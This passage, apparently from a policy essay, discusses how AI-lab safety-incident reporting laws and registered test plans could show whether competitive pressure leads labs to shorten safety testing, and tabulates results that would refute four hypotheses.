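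The best records would come from laws that require labs to report what they did. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the law covers only incidents that cause deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Most labs would therefore report nothing in most years, and researchers would have nothing to compare.

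Those records could improve. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to widen incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

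Counts of incidents would still depend on how thoroughly each lab searched its records, and they would increase whenever a law widened the definition of an incident, even if safety hadn't changed. Dated test plans would be more useful. If a lab had to register which tests it intended to run and for how long, and then report what it did, an auditor could see whether it shortened the plan after a rival's release. These records would measure corner-cutting directly and include the releases where nothing went wrong.

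### Results that would refute each hypothesis

To refute any of the hypotheses, a study must estimate the effect precisely enough to rule out one large enough to matter, such as the loss of two days' testing for each month a lab falls behind. A finding of "no significant effect" is not enough, because a small or noisy study could miss a real effect. If the estimates are that precise, the following results would count as refutations.

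| Hypothesis | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Laggard | Labs that still want to win skip no more steps after a rival's big surprise release than after a small one |
| Thin-lead | Leaders test for as long, and skip as few steps, when their lead is two weeks as when it is three months |
| Funding | Labs behave the same before and after a change of owner or a listing, as long as their position is steady |
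| Equal pressure on every lab | Omissions don't rise across the industry as more labs crowd the front |

Some results would refute only the simple versions of the hypotheses, in which position or funding alone drives corner-cutting. If independent labs cut corners when they fell behind but rich divisions didn't, position and funding would both matter. If only rich divisions cut corners when they fell behind, the labs would resemble the Japanese shipbuilders.
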